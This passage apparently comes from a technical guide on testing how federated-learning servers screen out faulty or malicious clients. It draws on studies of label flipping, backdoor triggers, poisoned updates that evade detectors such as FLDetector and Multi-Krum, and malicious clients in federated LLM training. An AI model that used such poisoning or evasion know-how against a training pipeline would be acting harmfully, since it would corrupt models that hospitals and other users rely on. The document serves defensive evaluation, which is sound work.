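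| A suspected fault at one hospital | Any | Confirmed cases from an inspection | Reduced weight until the inspection, then repair or exclusion | Treating a specialist as faulty |

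## Testing whether a score detects bad data or only unusual data

An operator might test a loss score on general clinics alone. With the shared model from the earlier four-client example, the score tells clinics with correct labels from those with 40 percent of their labels flipped every time. The average losses show that it does much worse once the test includes eye hospitals like the one in that example:

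| | Correct labels | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| General clinic | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Eye hospital | 0.98 | 1.16 |

A cutoff of 0.5 accepts every correctly labelled clinic and rejects every mislabelled one, but it also rejects every eye hospital, which wouldn't show up in a test on clinics alone. Raising the cutoff to 1.1 would accept the correctly labelled eye hospitals, but also every mislabelled clinic.

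*FedPCA* covers three of the four groups. It combines each client's loss with a second score to separate clients with common data, rare data and wrong labels, but it has no category for clients with both rare data and wrong labels.

### Designing the test

The operator should vary the faults and the differences between honest clients independently. Four levels of difference and six conditions (no fault, random label errors, consistent label errors, noisy inputs, a backdoor and altered updates) make 24 settings, each of which needs several runs. *ByzFL* (2025) describes free software that automates tests of such combinations.

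The runs without a fault matter because some methods reject clients even when nothing is wrong. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tested the clustering defence FLAME on CIFAR-10. FLAME classified 87 percent of clients correctly when 40 percent were malicious, but only 57 percent when none were. Every error in the second case was a false rejection, so FLAME rejected 43 percent of honest clients. A method that always rejects nearly half the clients can look accurate when nearly half of them are malicious.

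It also matters which client is faulty. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, made each hospital in a federation malicious in turn and, for each one, ran a control without that hospital in which the others trained on the same batches of data. This separates the harm done by the attack from the harm of losing the hospital's honest data.

In a heart-disease test with four hospitals, Cleveland held 41 percent of the training data. When Cleveland attacked, accuracy at the other hospitals fell by 15.4 points with plain averaging and 18.8 points with the median. Removing Cleveland without an attack lowered accuracy by 8.2 points with averaging and 19.1 with the median. Under the median, the attack therefore did almost no harm beyond the effect of losing Cleveland's data. Malkani attributes the drop mainly to this lost data, but the same loss lowered accuracy much less with averaging,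 so using the median also contributed.

The test should include some malicious clients that know the scoring rule. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's update from its past ones and flags clients whose updates depart from the prediction. When malicious clients stayed close to their predicted updates, some escaped detection in all but one of the settings. The detector also wrongly flagged honest clients in many of those settings.

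Finally, the operator should choose thresholds on one set of runs and measure performance on another. A single run is not enough, especially when clients differ greatly. In *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of clinical diagnosis, an accuracy measure scored from 0 to 1 varied by ±0.159 across repeated runs of FedAvg with identical settings at $\alpha=0.1$.

### What to report

Overall accuracy can rise even when a filter excludes every client with rare data. In an invented example, a federation has 90 general clinics, five eye hospitals and five clients with wrong labels. The test set has 980 common cases and 20 cases of a rare disease.

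| Measure | No screening | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| Corrupted clients accepted | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Honest clients rejected | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| General clinics rejected | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Eye hospitals rejected | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Common cases correct | 911 of 980 | 941 of 980 |
| Rare cases correct | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Screening raises accuracy by 1.8 points, catches every corrupted client and rejects only 5 percent of honest ones. But the honest clients it rejects are the eye hospitals, and the model no longer recognises the disease. This is visible only when the results are broken down by client group and type of case.

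Something similar happened in Malkani's heart-disease test when all four hospitals were honest. Accuracy was 74.3 percent with an average weighted by dataset size and 73.8 percent with a weighted median. But under the weighted median, the Swiss hospital, which held 6 percent of the training data, had no influence on the model, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0 to 58.8 percent.

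A test of a score should report both false rejections and missed corruption. The method in *SMTFL* (2025) found more than 97 percent of malicious clients at every level of heterogeneity tested, but it misclassified more honest clients when their data were highly imbalanced. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* similarly compares defences by their performance both with and without an attack, because improving one can worsen the other.

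Backdoors tend not to show up in ordinary accuracy, so they need a separate measure, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

### The aircraft-engine study

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) used the same federation to test both honest differences between clients and attacks. The four clients represented airlines with 50 engines each, using simulated data from NASA. Engines at two airlines failed only from compressor wear, while at the other two the fan could also wear out. The model estimated how many operating cycles each engine had left and whether it would fail within 30 cycles.

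The first part of the August 2026 study had only honest clients. A model trained on all the clients' data had a root-mean-square error of 13.77 cycles, and clients that trained alone averaged 17.92. The researchers measured how much of this gap each method closed.

| Method | Error, cycles | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 17.95 | −1% |
| Weights based on validation scores | 17.49 | 10% |
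| Limiting how far local training moves the model | 17.07 | 21% |
| Personal final layers for each client | 15.02 | 70% |

The result for plain averaging comes from a single run, so it may not be typical. In the second part of the study, plain averaging without an attack had an average error of 16.59 over five runs, which would close 32 percent of the gap and beat both weaker remedies. The personal models also had an easier test, because the researchers tested each one only on engines like its own client's.

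In the second part, one client planted a backdoor that made the model report a failing engine as healthy when a temperature sensor gave a certain unusual reading. In another test, two of the four clients reversed and enlarged their updates. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Rule | Error, no attack | Error with backdoor | Backdoor success | Error, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16.6 | 16.9 | 95% | 84.0 |
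| Median | 16.7 | 17.4 | 50% | 84.0 |
| Krum | 18.7 | 19.6 | 6% | 24.0 |

With plain averaging, the backdoor worked 95 percent of the time but raised the ordinary error by only 0.3 cycles, less than the variation between runs. Krum was the only rule that coped with both attacks, but it did not help with honest differences between clients. Without an attack, its error was higher than the average error of clients that trained alone.

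Personal final layers didn't protect against the backdoor either, because it had entered the part of the model that all clients shared. The backdoor worked 63 percent of the time on the honest clients' models, ranging from 14 to 100 percent in individual runs. Applying Krum to the shared part and keeping the final layers personal cut this to 2.8 percent, but the error was 17.6 cycles, compared with 15.8 for personal layers alone under the same attack.

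The combination also worked with six clients, where the backdoor succeeded 4.2 percent of the time. It worked less well on harder data with more varied flying conditions, where the success rate was 14.7 percent. The attacker always used the same trigger and didn't try to disguise its updates. Mitra and colleagues cite an attack that did disguise its updates and got past Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, with success rates of up to 97 percent. The study therefore supports testing the two problems together, but doesn't show that this combination would stop a determined attacker.

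### Whether contribution scores agree

A client's value also depends on what the operator wants from the model. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, gave each client four approximate Shapley values, one for its contribution to each of these properties:

- **Performance** is accuracy on the test set.
- **Reliability** is the share of predictions that stay the same when the inputs contain random noise.
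- **Resilience** is the share of correct predictions that survive small changes designed to cause errors.
- **Fairness** is one minus the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a certain answer. For census records, the groups were men and women.

The February 2026 study used census records, CIFAR-10 images and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients. The film reviews had no fairness score. Pejo compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With 20 clients, the correlations between the performance score and the other scores were all between −0.08 and 0.08. With 4 clients, they ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. The reliability and resilience scores agreed better with each other, with correlations above 0.5 when 4 clients had different data.

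Pejo concludes that the other scores are largely independent of performance and that correlations larger than 0.1 are exceptions. Of the 16 four-client correlations, 11 are larger than 0.1, whether positive or negative. This doesn't contradict the conclusion, because rankings of four clients vary a lot by chance. If there were no relationship, the average correlation over five runs would typically differ from zero by about 0.26.

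Noise may also explain the low correlations. In half the tests, every client had the same mix of data, so the clients differed little and their scores may have been mostly noise. Noisy scores correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. The tests also had no corrupted clients. Still, the results give an operator reason to check more than accuracy before paying or excluding anyone, because a hospital that adds little accuracy might make the model more reliable on blurred scans.

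### How far benchmark results carry over

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers and found that about 30 percent relied on MNIST, half used clients with the same mix of data, and 40 percent used only simple attacks. Just 4 percent reported results for individual clients. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) finds that most studies still use a single non-IID setting with fairly simple differences in label mix. In *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*, Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues (2026) tested 50 clients, but they relied on Dirichlet splits and included no corrupted clients.

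The choice of dataset can reverse a result. Khan and colleagues found that when 20 percent of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1 percent accuracy on MNIST but about 50 percent on CIFAR-10. FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, and flagged no honest ones. It missed every malicious client on FEMNIST, which is naturally split by writer. The researchers explain that honest updates were further apart on FEMNIST, so malicious ones didn't stand out.

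The results also depend on how researchers split the data among clients. On the clothing pictures, Khan and colleagues compared a Dirichlet split with one that creates groups of similar clients. At the most uneven settings and without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 86 percent accuracy with the Dirichlet split and 84 percent with the grouped one. Under the same attack, accuracy fell to 59 percent with the Dirichlet split and 75 percent with the grouped one.

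Natural splits also give clients different amounts of data. In Malkani's study of skin images from six centres, the largest centre held 53 percent of the training data, so a median weighted by dataset size always matched that centre's update. When that centre was malicious, the attack lowered performance by 25 points with the weighted median but only 4 with the unweighted median. This problem can't appear in a test with equal-sized clients.

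With the ordinary median and no attack, the client with the most unusual updates had about half its normal influence in both the heart-disease test and the skin test. That client was the Swiss hospital in the heart-disease test and the largest centre in the skin test, so small hospitals are not always the ones that lose influence.

These clients are more realistic, but Malkani still generated the faults. An operator could test the score on real mistakes by asking specialists to relabel a sample of one hospital's scans. One test client would then train on the original labels and another on the corrected ones.

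Tests on language models have their own weaknesses. *FedLNS* (2026) trained a GPT model across clients with the same mix of text. When the share of malicious clients rose from zero to 40 percent, perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, rose by 28 percent with plain averaging, 36 percent with the trimmed mean and 3 percent with the paper's own method. But that method had a perplexity of about 1,247 even without malicious clients, so the model could barely predict text. These results may not carry over to a useful model.

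*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise malicious updates to the larger models Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Honest clients had ordinary chatbot conversations, while malicious clients had separate collections of harmful material. A classifier could do well by learning which collection an update came from. A harder test would add honest clients with conversations from other sources, such as medical advice or another language.

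Scale can make attacks look weaker as well as stronger. Khan and colleagues also trained a language model with about 340,000 simulated clients, each holding one Stack Overflow user's posts. An attack by 20 percent of these clients did serious damage under plain averaging, but an attack by fewer than 2 percent had no measurable effect.

### Planting clients with known faults

A test before launch can't show how a score will behave after new clients join or scanners wear out. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* recommends attack tests before each new model goes into use, continued monitoring, and a way to return to an earlier version. An operator can also plant test clients in the live system:

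1. A hospital lends scans whose labels specialists have checked. The operator makes two copies, one with correct labels and one with a known fault, and does the same with a set of rare cases.
2. Each copy trains as a separate client, with the same software, timing and number of examples as a real one.
3. The server scores the test clients but keeps their updates out of the shared model.
4. The operator compares how often the server rejects each copy.

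If a score compares clients with one another, the server should add the test clients one at a time and score the real clients without them. Otherwise a planted fault could change decisions about real clients. Multi-Krum, for example, removes a fixed number of updates, so it might remove a test client's update and keep a real one that it would otherwise have removed.

Testing with a planted backdoor requires a separate copy of the model, because the operator has to apply the planted update to see whether the backdoor works. To look for real backdoors, Mitra and colleagues suggest testing the shared model on inputs that contain triggers, either every round or at regular intervals. This finds only backdoors whose triggers resemble the ones tested.

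Catching a few planted faults is weak evidence that the server will catch others. If it catches ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 percent requires 59 catches in a row. The 59 faults must be independent, so planting one faulty dataset 59 times isn't enough.

The results can also help estimate how many real clients are corrupted. If the server rejects a share $R$ of real clients, a share $r_m$ of planted faulty ones and a share $r_h$ of planted clean ones, the estimated share of corrupted clients is

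$$\pi = \frac{R-r_h}{r_m-r_h}.$$

With $R=12$ percent, $r_m=90$ percent and $r_h=10$ percent, the estimate is 2.5 percent. This assumes the server rejects real clients at the same rates as planted clients of the same kind. If the planted clean clients had only common cases, but the server rejects 12 percent of real honest clients because some are specialists, the correct estimate is zero.
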